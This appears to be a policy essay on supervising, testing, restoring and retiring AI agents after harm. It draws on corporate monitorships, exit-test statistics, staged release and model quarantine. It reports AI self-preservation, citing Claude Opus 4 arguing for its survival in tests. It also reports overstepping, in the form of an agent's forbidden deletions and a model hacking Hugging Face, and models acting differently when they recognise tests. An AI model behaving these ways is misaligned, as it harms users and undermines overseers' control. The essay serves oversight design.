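
Ford and Hess worried that monitors come to see the company as a client. Both arrangements had safeguards against this, although the company paid in each case. Meta proposed the reviewer, but the government had to consent and could name its own candidate, and a court would choose if they still disagreed. Nobody who had worked for either side on the matter was eligible. Candidates also had to disclose any other work for either side in the previous five years. The consulting firm Guidehouse became the reviewer.

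Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart accepted some stricter terms. The monitor's pay could not depend on its findings, and the monitor could not trade in Upstart's shares. Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause, explained in writing. Each day without a monitor added a day to the monitoring period, so Upstart could not shorten it by leaving the post empty. An AI developer could accept all of these terms.

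The budget was less well designed. Upstart's total bill could not exceed $1.75 million, and if the first year cost more than $600,000, the parties would negotiate savings, possibly including fewer reports. A cap protects a company from a monitor who expands the job to bill more hours. But if the work becomes expensive because the system is misbehaving, the monitor may run short of money when monitoring is most needed. In addition to the capped budget, a developer could pay into a reserve that a regulator releases for unexpected problems.

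The monitor also needs suitable powers. PG&E's monitor had no authority over wildfire risks until fires had killed dozens of people. Ford and Hess describe how widely such powers have varied. Some of the trustees whom courts appointed to clean up labour unions could negotiate contracts and call strikes, while others could not even remove a corrupt member. US securities regulators had courts put some companies under receivers, but the receivers' legal duties made it hard for them to show initiative in running a business, and their presence damaged the company's reputation. In milder cases the regulators used advisers, who could not act without the board.

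For an AI agent, something in between seems right. The monitor shouldn't run the developer's business, but it should be able to pause one function, such as deletion, without asking first. The developer could appeal while the function stays off. If the monitor finds a danger that its original instructions don't cover, it should also be able to ask a regulator or court to widen them.

### What the monitor can see

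Meta gave Guidehouse totals for each housing ad, broken down by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that the reviewer recalculated Meta's results from these totals and found no difference. This confirms that Meta's arithmetic was right, but not that the totals were, because both calculations started from them. Guidehouse also tested Meta's methods on its own artificial data, which was a more thorough check but still didn't cover the real records.

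In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) worked around the lack of access by buying ads. They ran the same ad with and without the correction system and compared the results, using only tools available to any advertiser. The official reviewer ran no test ads. A monitor supervising an AI agent could similarly open an ordinary customer account and give the agent ordinary jobs, without telling the developer which account or when. Carnival would have found it much harder to prepare secretly for inspections if it hadn't known which visitors were inspectors.

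Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and they are becoming harder to monitor. The monitor therefore needs logs of the agent's real work as well as test results, and the developer must keep those logs where neither the agent nor the developer's sales staff can alter them.

Disputes about access also need to be settled quickly. If Meta and its reviewer disagreed about what information was necessary, they had ten business days to settle it, and then Meta and the government had a further period for talks before anyone went to court. A delay of several weeks may be tolerable when the reviewer reports every four months, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Upstart's agreement handled one such question better. The company could withhold source code and details of its algorithm, but the monitor decided how much of them it reasonably needed.

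Even with good access, a monitor can end up studying an outdated system. Relman Colfax, the monitor for Upstart, found an alternative to Upstart's model that would probably have met the company's needs while rejecting fewer Black applicants. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished the analysis, according to Relman Colfax's page about the case. The monitor could then recommend only that Upstart apply the same methods to its current and future models. An AI developer may also update an agent during a review, so it should give the monitor each new version before customers get it and store every old one.

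### Choosing what to measure

Meta's targets were unusually precise. For each housing ad, Meta compared how the ad's impressions (the times it was shown) were divided between groups, such as men and women, with how the impressions of all ads shown to eligible people over the last 30 days were divided. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two splits. If the eligible split is 50% men and 50% women, and the ad's split is 65% and 35%, the differences are 15 points each and the variance is 15%, which is the share of the ad's impressions that Meta would have to move from men to women to close the gap.

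The targets set the percentage of ads that had to have a variance of 10% or less, or of 5% or less. The results are for May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | Ads with at least 300 impressions: target | Result | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
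| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat all eight targets. Guidehouse noticed that Meta's calculations left out some impressions, such as those where Meta didn't know the user's sex, and that some of its samples of users were too small. But Meta beat the targets by more than these problems could explain.

Imana and colleagues argue that a company could meet such targets without helping many people. The targets count impressions, so Meta could balance an ad's figures by showing it repeatedly to the same few women. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could correct only the small advertisers' ads. It could also even out the groups by showing an ad to fewer men rather than more women. They establish that the settlement allowed these things, but not that Meta did them deliberately.

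Their experiments found that the system reduced variance, as intended, but each ad reached fewer different people for the same money, so advertisers in effect paid for the correction. When the researchers instead split an ad's budget between groups themselves, the ad reached more people in every group than it did under Meta's system, and at lower cost. The loss therefore came from how Meta met the targets and was avoidable. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) explains these choices to lawyers and enforcement agencies, who will have to negotiate the next such settlement.

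A target for the logistics firm's agent could go wrong in similar ways. PG&E hurried to meet its inspection targets by counting stretches of power line with few trees, and an agent judged only on making fewer wrongful deletions could pass by doing hardly any work. The monitor should therefore record how much useful work the agent completes, how often it tries to delete something it shouldn't, and how many records each attempt would have destroyed. It should include attempts that a safeguard blocked, because they show what the agent might do if the safeguard failed.

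### What to publish

AIG's monitor filed reports for years that the public still can't read, but the Justice Department put Guidehouse's reports on Meta online, with targets and results. The settlement called for a report every four months until mid-2026, but the department's case page lists only five, the last from October 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so the page has no results for the final year and a half of supervision.

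Upstart's monitor published four reports but could not include the company's results on any specific test. The parties also had to try to keep the public reports from implying that Upstart was legally liable. Upstart and the two advocacy groups received drafts for comment, but the monitor made the final decision on most changes.

A short summary can also make findings sound better than they were. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) states that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". The monitor, Relman Colfax, had in fact found some affecting Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to require further review under its method. The threshold may be sensible, but readers should be able to judge it for themselves.

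Some of what a monitor learns may be too sensitive to publish. METR's 2026 agreement with Anthropic, for example, lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. A monitor can still tell readers where removing such information matters to its conclusions. METR did this in its report on the Hugging Face break-in, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information.

In the opening case, the monitor should publish its targets, every result including the failures, and any recommendation that the developer refuses. It can leave out passwords, customers' data and instructions for repeating the harm. A second outsider, perhaps at a government agency, should read the full version and say publicly whether the missing parts would change the conclusions.

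### What happens if the company breaks its promise

After Boeing breached its first agreement, much negotiation led to weaker supervision. Public Citizen found that prosecutors seldom act on a breach. *Follow-up Enforcement* (Jennings, 2021) gives several reasons. Investigators often don't discover new violations, and they would rather work on new cases than go back to old settlements. If they do discover a breach, they need approval within their agency and have to respect the company's contractual and procedural rights. The usual penalty, reviving the original case, is so severe that they hesitate to use it.

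Meta's settlement had a milder procedure, but it was slow. If Meta missed its targets for one four-month period, it had to explain why and say how it would respond. The government could start formal dispute resolution over the targets only after Meta missed them for two periods in a row, and then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court. About a year could pass between the start of the first missed period and a judge's involvement, including the time needed to prepare and check reports.

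Upstart's agreement had almost no force when the company and its monitor disagreed. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but refused an important one about how to choose between models. US law requires a lender to adopt a less discriminatory model if it would reasonably meet the lender's legitimate needs. How accurately a model will predict repayment can only be estimated, so Relman Colfax proposed that Upstart accept a less discriminatory model if its likely performance fell within the current model's range of uncertainty. Upstart replied that this would make its models unacceptably inaccurate.

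The monitor wasn't persuaded, but conceded that a court might require the alternative's measured performance to be equal. It warned that lenders might then rarely adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing "could largely favor process over substantive change". The warning is serious because a lender can search for fairer models every month and reject each one for being very slightly less accurate. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved.

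The agreement had obliged Upstart to adopt the recommendations. If Upstart refused, the advocacy groups could not ask a court to enforce the promised reforms, because only the promises about confidentiality were enforceable in court. They could only end the agreement and recover their right to sue over discrimination. They had given up that right only for the agreement's term, so the threat weakened as the end approached.

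Upstart and its monitor might have avoided the impasse by agreeing at the start on how much accuracy the company should give up for a fairer model. In the opening case, a safer agent may similarly be slower or ask a person for help more often. The developer and monitor should decide how much of each is acceptable before either knows which version that decision will favor.

An AI developer also has an advantage over prosecutors, because it can make the consequence of a breach small and automatic. If the agent attempts another forbidden deletion, the software can withdraw the agent's permission to delete anything until the monitor has investigated. This inconveniences customers somewhat but doesn't put anybody out of work, so people will be less reluctant to do it than to prosecute an aircraft manufacturer. If the developer itself breaks a promise, for instance by editing the logs, a daily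 fine on the company that rises the longer the breach lasts would suit better than restricting the agent.

### Credit for results

Supervision often ends on a set date, whether or not the problem is solved. Corporate monitorships usually last 18 to 36 months, according to Ford and Hess. When the parties in the Meta case agreed on targets, the Justice Department announced that the court's oversight would run until 27 June 2026. After that date, the settlement did not require Meta to keep the correction system running or report on it, or require anyone to measure whether the disparities returned.

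A month before the end date, Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for advertisers, still barred housing advertisers from choosing an audience by sex or postal code. These rules limit what an advertiser can ask for, but they can't replace the correction system, which acts on the choices Meta's software makes after the advertiser has chosen an audience.

Jennings criticises the wider practice of rewarding companies for promised reforms. A company caught paying bribes gets a lower penalty for agreeing to train its staff and improve its accounts. It gets this reduction at the settlement, before anyone knows whether the training will work. The authorities can withdraw the reduction if the company offends again, but they rarely do. The public therefore gives up part of the penalty in return for prevention it may not get.

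Jennings' alternative, follow-up enforcement, would give a company credit only for results it has demonstrated. The authority and the company would first set objectives. The company would then look for the root causes, carry out a plan, develop ways to assess it and adjust it where it fell short, repeating these steps as necessary. A final assessment would decide the credit. The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo worked somewhat like this, since the bank couldn't grow until its supervisors accepted the improvements.

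Companies have difficulty demonstrating results because serious offences are rare and often hidden. A firm with no detected bribes for two years may have paid none, or it may have avoided detection through luck or care. The approach could also tempt a company not to look for its own violations, since finding one would delay its reward. An authority can reduce this temptation by being much more lenient about violations the company reports than about those somebody else discovers.

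It should work better for an AI agent, which may do more tasks in a week than a bribery-prone sales office does in years. The developer would get the agent's permissions back, and perhaps a reduction in its own fine, only after the agent passed an exit test. Everyone would need to know in advance what the test was.

### How much clean conduct is enough

Suppose the agent does n independent tasks and never attempts a forbidden deletion. If the probability of an attempt on each task is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

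With 300 clean replays, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is too loose for a widely used agent. If 5,000 businesses each give it 20 tasks a day, a rate just under 1% could mean nearly 1,000 attempted deletions among its 100,000 daily tasks. The tester needs roughly 300,000 clean tasks to show a rate below 1 in 100,000, and even that rate would allow about one attempt a day.

Supervised work can supply that many tasks if the monitor can pool results from many customers. All 5,000 businesses together would complete 300,000 tasks in three days, whereas the logistics firm alone would take about 41 years. This is a strong reason to have one monitor for the agent rather than one for each customer.

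The calculation depends on several assumptions that a developer could easily break, with or without meaning to:

- The tasks must resemble the agent's future work. Replaying one night at the logistics firm 300,000 times would reveal a lot about that night and little about the agent's work at a hospital.
- The tasks must be independent. If a thousand of them come from the same customer with the same instructions, they count for far fewer than a thousand.
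- The monitor must notice every attempt. If it notices only half, it needs twice as many clean tasks for the same bound.
- The agent must stay the same. A new version of the model starts again from zero, or at least needs good evidence that the old results still apply.
- Every test must count. An agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks cleanly. A developer that could try 20 times and report only the best attempt would have about a 63% chance of a pass.

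One failure doesn't have to end the process. A single attempt in n tasks raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer could still show a rate below 1% with about 475 tasks instead of 300. But the developer should have to find out why the failure happened rather than dismiss it as bad luck. If the developer then changes the agent, the count starts again.

For some harms, no practical number of clean tasks is enough. If a single wrong command could destroy a hospital's patient records for good, a bound of 1 in 100,000 is not very reassuring. It would be better to permanently deny the agent that command, or keep backups it can't reach, than to wait for a convincing statistic.

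### Releasing the agent in steps

The developer could return the agent's permissions gradually and ask for stronger evidence at each stage. The figures in this table are only an illustration, based on the 3/n rule.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Clean tasks needed to move on | Rate this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Suggest deletions for a person to carry out | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
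| Own records | Delete the customer's own records, with backups | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Limited release | Use all its old permissions at a few hundred businesses | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| General release | Use all its old permissions everywhere | None, but unannounced checks continue | |

A clean record at one stage is only partial evidence of how an agent will behave at the next. An agent that can't reach a supplier's database has no chance to misuse it, and a person who approves every deletion may be correcting the agent's mistakes without recording them. So the count should restart when the agent gets a new permission. If the agent attempts anything forbidden, it should go back at least one stage.

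Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how costly a gradual return can be. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In spring 2024, its cars returned to the road in Arizona, at first with human drivers and later with the software driving and a person ready to take over.

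General Motors' robotaxis never returned to carrying the public without a driver. In December 2024 the company stopped funding the business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The closure therefore doesn't show whether the repaired software would have passed a fair exit test. A developer with one main product may also run out of money before it can collect enough evidence. This is a reason to set the stages by number of tasks instead of fixed periods, since a busy system completes tasks quickly.

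Cruise also needed supervision of both its software and the company itself. The person at the wheel could correct the software's driving but not the company's conduct. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report about the crash, and it accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and a $500,000 fine.

The outside monitor should keep making unannounced checks after general release, because the corporate evidence doesn't show that good conduct will last once the monitor leaves. These checks can be much cheaper than full supervision. The monitor could keep a few ordinary customer accounts and use them at random times, and the developer could keep supplying a random sample of logs. It makes sense to check more often after a model update, a new permission or a sharp rise in use, since the earlier tests may no longer apply. The agreement should specify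 who pays for the checks and for how long, or they will probably stop when the monitor's contract ends.

The agreement should also limit how many times the agent can return to the first stage. Each round of retraining and testing exposes customers to some risk and gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. If the agent has been sent back three times for the same fault, the monitor should ask the developer to justify keeping it in service.

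## Retiring the system

If the developer can't justify another round of retraining, it has to decide how thoroughly to retire the agent. It could stop selling the agent but keep using the model internally. It could lock the weights away, or destroy them along with everything built from them. These measures guard against different dangers, and some destroy evidence.

### What retirement can mean

Quarantine means locking away a model's weights so that nobody can run it while its future is undecided. The table compares it with the other ways to retire a model.

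| Measure | What it prevents | Can the developer reverse it? | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending public access | Harm through the developer's own service | Yes, often within hours | It survives, but outside researchers can't test the model |
| Quarantining the weights | Harm from any use, including by staff, unless somebody steals the weights | Yes, as long as it keeps the keys | It survives, but replay tests have to wait |
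| Deleting the weights | Any further use or theft, if no copy survives | No; retraining would give a similar model, not the same one | Nobody can ever run a replay test again |
| Deleting derivative models | The same fault turning up in models trained from this one | No, though merely stopping them is reversible | Investigators can't test whether those models inherited the fault |
| Deleting training data | Training another model on the same material | Only if it can collect the data again | The record of how the model learned the fault disappears |

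Deleting training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. If the developer in the opening case deleted the examples that taught its agent to remove obstacles, the agent would stay the same and the best clue to its behaviour would be gone. Keeping the data makes sense at least until investigators have finished with it.

Companies also use the word "retired" loosely. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. A regulator who orders a developer to retire a model should therefore specify who must lose access to it.

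### The models behind the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that did most of the hacking. It had no public access to end, because the model had never been available to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff said by 23 July 2026 that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked down its weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It moved the family's checkpoints (versions saved during training) to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys.

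On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement of the incident to say that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day, staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting a little use. It may have been a sibling of the main model rather than a copy, in which case the announcement was accurate. But OpenAI took six days after the lockdown to find everything, even though it was searching its own computers during a company-wide emergency. Before accepting that a model is retired, an outside supervisor should ask for a list of every checkpoint, where it is stored and who last ran it.

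The conditions for bringing models back are fairly general. OpenAI approves each workload separately, restricts the computing environment, network access and prompts, and requires monitoring and review. Nearly all of these conditions concern the model's surroundings, and the technical report doesn't set a behavioural test that this particular family must pass. A model with the same tendencies could meet the conditions if OpenAI contained it securely enough. That may be acceptable for research but would be a poor basis for selling the model to customers.

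OpenAI had recently handled another model in a way that looks more like an exit test, because the company had to deal with the model's failures before it came back. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It then improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

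The quarantine also limited the outside investigation. In one set of transcripts that METR received, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the two that METR could run. METR had earlier suggested that investigators of such incidents ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question was outside the agreed scope, and it would be very hard to answer without running the research model. OpenAI can still let someone investigate it, because it locked the weights away instead of deleting them.

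### Copies and successors

When a company is dissolved, its people keep what they know. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, closed in 2018. Some of its former staff, who still had their skills and contacts, were soon working together at new firms, including Data Propria in the United States.

A copied model carries over much more than a former employee does, because a copy of the weights reproduces the whole model, while an employee remembers only part of the old business and has to persuade new colleagues to adopt it. But a developer can search its own storage for copies and delete them, and nobody can delete an employee's memories.

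A developer can't retire a model once it has published the weights. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that open models are widely considered to be three to six months behind the models that attacked Hugging Face. Users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Many of the largest technology companies nevertheless signed a letter after the attack urging the US government not to ban open models. There are good arguments for such models, and Hugging Face itself used some to investigate the break-in. But the developer of an open model has to consider the risks before release.

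Successors are harder to deal with than copies, because a fault can pass to a new model through a company's training methods. The agents that broke back into an OpenAI service on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release, although the two models differed in the later training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. In September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. The company planned to release Astra but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

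OpenAI could quarantine one dangerous family of models while preparing to sell another very capable one, so the quarantine can have been only a small part of the remedy, though none of this proves that Astra inherited a fault from the quarantined family. The training methods mattered more than the quarantine. OpenAI plans to filter out model-written training data that could reinforce misconduct, and to test models that it uses only internally, including "teachers" for other models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, while smaller runs provided more evidence about how its models behave.

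In the opening case, the developer could retire the agent and launch a replacement under a new name a week later. If the replacement learned from the old agent's outputs, or from the same badly designed tasks, it may behave much the same. Any order to retire the agent should therefore require the developer to test derivative models for the same fault and shut down those that have it. Deleting every derivative without testing would be simpler, but it could remove many harmless products, since developers often train one model on another's outputs.

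### Orders to delete models

The FTC has been ordering companies to delete models and algorithms for several years. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data and any algorithms that came from it, although the company had already gone bankrupt.

A 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, was more detailed. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. It also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to similar terms over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without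 their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. Rite Aid's 2023 order also covered models.

These orders take away something that a company should never have had, so the FTC didn't need to show that the models themselves were dangerous. A company that deleted improperly obtained photos but kept the model built from them would still benefit from the photos. By contrast, the logistics firm's agent may have been trained on lawful data, and the danger lies in what it does. Deleting the agent would prevent that danger, but so would a secure quarantine, which would also preserve the evidence.

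Even a sweeping deletion order may have little effect on a company's business. Everalbum had already closed its app and begun selling facial recognition under the name Paravision. It said that its latest model didn't use Ever users' data. If so, the order did not affect its main product.

Checking compliance is difficult because an inspector has to establish that something no longer exists. Cambridge Analytica assured Facebook that it had deleted the data, but journalists reported in 2018 that copies survived. A sworn statement to a government agency is stronger than such an assurance, since lying in one is a crime. FTC orders typically also require companies to keep records and answer the agency's questions. But an honest manager can swear to a deletion without knowing about a forgotten backup, and OpenAI's late discovery shows how easily that could happen with a model.

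An AI developer could provide better proof if, from the start, it recorded a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint and logged each copy. An inspector could then compare this list with storage records, backups and logs of computing use. If the developer had also encrypted every copy, destroying the keys would make them all unreadable, including any that staff had overlooked. To find derivatives, the inspector would also need records of which models were trained using the weights or outputs of others. These checks would still miss an unencrypted copy that somebody had taken home before the list existed.

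### Arthur Andersen and the fear of collapse

Arthur Andersen is the usual example of a company destroyed by a conviction. In the autumn of 2001, as regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of documents about their work for Enron. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice the following March. Clients were already leaving, and many more left before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. The Supreme Court later unanimously reversed the conviction because the judge had told the jury it could convict without finding that the staff knew they were doing wrong.

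But it isn't clear that the conviction caused the collapse. An auditor's business depends on trust, and Andersen had lost much of that through Enron and earlier accounting scandals, so it might have collapsed anyway. Much of its business also continued elsewhere. Rival firms took on clients and whole teams of staff, former partners helped to found Huron Consulting, and other former partners started a tax firm that later acquired the Andersen name.

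In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff tested whether convictions had put other companies out of business. He studied the publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes from 2001 to 2010 and found that none had failed because of its conviction, though some had failed for other reasons. This is strong evidence against the idea that a conviction usually destroys a large company.

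Markoff's study is weaker evidence that prosecutors could safely have convicted the companies they spared. If prosecutors gave deferred prosecution agreements to the firms most likely to collapse, the convicted firms were the sturdier ones, and we can't infer from their survival what would have happened to the others. A company can also survive while laying off thousands of people. Still, anyone who cites Andersen to argue against a conviction should have to explain why the company in question is more like an audit firm than like the companies in Markoff's study.

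The same applies to a developer who argues that retiring a model would ruin the company. Andersen lost permission to do its main job, whereas a developer with several models can lose one and keep selling the rest. Anthropic's other models stayed available when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A start-up whose only product is the logistics agent has a better argument, and so do customers who have no substitute. But a transition period or a restricted version of the agent could help both, and would be better than leaving a dangerous agent in full service.

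### When users lose a model

Retiring a system can take away something users value, even when a replacement is ready. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. That August, it removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users were upset, some because they relied on GPT-4o for creative work and others because they missed its warm manner. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers.

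On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It had also tried to give its newer models some of the warmth that people had missed. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The withdrawal applied only to ChatGPT, and at that point developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

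Since OpenAI presented this as a product decision, the case isn't evidence about how people react to a safety retirement, but it does give some idea of the losses. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, 0.1% could easily be several hundred thousand, and some of them regarded GPT-4o as a companion. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, calls the attachment misguided because he thinks such a servile model risks reinforcing its users' prejudices. He may be right, but the distress was real either way. A logistics firm has less to lose, because it needs its records reconciled and doesn't much care which agent does it. Its main burden would be testing and setting up a new one.

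OpenAI's quick reversal in August is a warning for companies that retire a model for safety reasons. Customers will also ask for a useful but dangerous model back, and the company will lose money while it refuses. It would be sensible to write down the conditions for a return before the complaints start.

### Should the developer keep the weights?

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models that get significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

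Two of Anthropic's reasons are easy to accept. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The research argument is stronger after a serious incident, because somebody may later invent a test that reveals what went wrong.

The safety reason is more debatable. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it learned that Anthropic would replace it, especially if the new model didn't share its values. It preferred ethical means but sometimes misbehaved when it had none. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if they aren't erased. This seems plausible, but the commitments offer no evidence that the promise changes what models do, and a model that objects to its successor's values might not be reassured by being stored. Anthropic could test this by running the same scenarios with and without the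 promise.

Haggstrom objects to adopting any policy in order to avoid provoking an AI. He argues that nobody should have built and deployed a model so dangerous that people have to placate it. That is good advice for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it is less helpful to one that has already released a model and may soon have to retire it safely.

Anthropic's last reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It therefore interviews models before retiring them and records the preferences they express, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral views about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users. Anthropic provided both. Claude Opus 3 said it wanted somewhere to publish its reflections,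 and Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

These interviews are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. Haggstrom still thinks the possibility of harming a model deserves some precaution. Keeping the weights is a reasonable precaution when it costs little, because people could later restore a model they were wrong to retire, but not one they had deleted. The possible harm to the model would not justify leaving the logistics agent in service, and a model's wish to continue shouldn't outweigh a serious danger to people.

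The best argument for deletion is that somebody could steal the weights. Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic discovers, after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Because an outsider might steal the stored weights, or an AI system might smuggle them out, he thinks the company should break its promise to keep them. The commitments contain no exception for such a model, which seems a mistake. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping the weights offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study them until a fixed deletion date. This would remove much of the risk while preserving the evidence until that date. The date should probably trigger a review instead of automatic deletion, in case an investigation or trial is still under way.

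Anthropic's promise also leaves open what happens if the company fails. Model weights might then be among its most valuable assets, and whoever wound up the business would have reason to sell them to the highest bidder. A buyer that had made no such promise could put a retired model back into service. For a model retired after serious harm, a regulator could prevent this by requiring the restrictions to pass to any buyer, and the weights to be destroyed if no buyer will accept those restrictions.

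## Choosing among the remedies and making the choice binding

The developer in the opening case can restore an earlier version of the agent, restrict it, run it under supervision or retire it, and people outside the company may have no say in the choice. Companies have usually made this choice themselves. After most recorded AI incidents, there is no public evidence that anyone changed the system.

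### What companies have done so far

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents that volunteers had collected in a public database, mostly from news reports. They sorted the responses to 200 of these incidents into ten kinds of action, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for the same actions in the full set.

| Response | Incidents | Most frequent initiator |
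|---|---|---|
| Public statement by whoever was responsible | 541 (51%) | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 (34%) | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Lawsuit or other legal complaint | 176 (17%) | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content, or a product recall | 121 (11%) | AI companies (97) |
| Fine, prosecution or other punishment | 114 (11%) | Regulators and governments (101) |
| Change to the system's design | 112 (11%) | AI companies (109) |
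| Public outcry | 95 (9%) | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 (7%) | Regulators and governments (54) |
| Compensation | 65 (6%) | AI companies (53) |
| Lasting shutdown of a product or feature | 47 (4%) | AI companies (39) |

Companies initiated 109 of the 112 design changes. Regulators investigated 220 incidents but helped initiate only about six shutdowns. The study's ten categories don't include supervised operation, so any instance of it would appear under another category.

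These counts are rough. When Xiao and colleagues compared the model's answers with human coding, it was right about the action 87% of the time and about who took it 79% of the time. Errors matter most for rare responses, so the 47 shutdowns may include some mistakes. The finding about design changes is more reliable, because even if a fifth of the labels were wrong, companies would still have initiated most of the changes. Companies also make changes they never announce, which the database would miss.

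The study doesn't measure whether any of the changes worked. It found that companies rarely have to explain a shutdown or stick to it, and that similar features sometimes reappear in modified form. So besides a good method for choosing a remedy, somebody has to be able to hold the company to the choice.

### A rule for choosing

Six things matter: how severe the harm is, what caused it, how likely it is to recur, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the developer controls every copy, and how much harm the agent's substitutes would do. Some of these rule a remedy out altogether, while others only count for or against it. A developer or regulator could take them in this order:

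1. Discard any remedy that doesn't address the cause, such as rollback to a version with the same fault, or that the developer can't carry out.
2. If one more failure could do grave and permanent damage, switch off the function that could cause it, whatever the averages suggest.
3. For each remaining remedy, estimate the harm per day. This is the number of tasks the agent would still do, multiplied by its rate of harm, plus the number of tasks that would go elsewhere, multiplied by the substitute's rate. If some harms are much worse than others, weight them by severity.
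4. If two remedies come out about equal, choose the one that is easier to undo and preserves more evidence.

The third step includes substitutes because the work remains after the agent is gone. The logistics firm would still have to reconcile its stock records, and a clerk or another company's agent can also delete the wrong orders.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an agent does 200,000 tasks a day and causes one harm per 50,000 tasks, or four a day. All the figures here are invented except the effect of supervision. The developer could return to an earlier version, which caused one harm per 200,000 tasks. It could also restrict the agent, which would prevent 80% of the agent's harms but send 30,000 tasks a day to a substitute that causes one harm per 100,000 tasks. If the developer retired the agent, the substitute would do all the work.

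For supervision, the table uses the 18–25% fall in recorded violations that Gallo and colleagues estimated for companies with monitors.

| Remedy | Harms by the agent | Harms by the substitute | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Rollback | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restriction | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Retirement | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Supervision | 3 to 3.3 | 0 | 3 to 3.3 |

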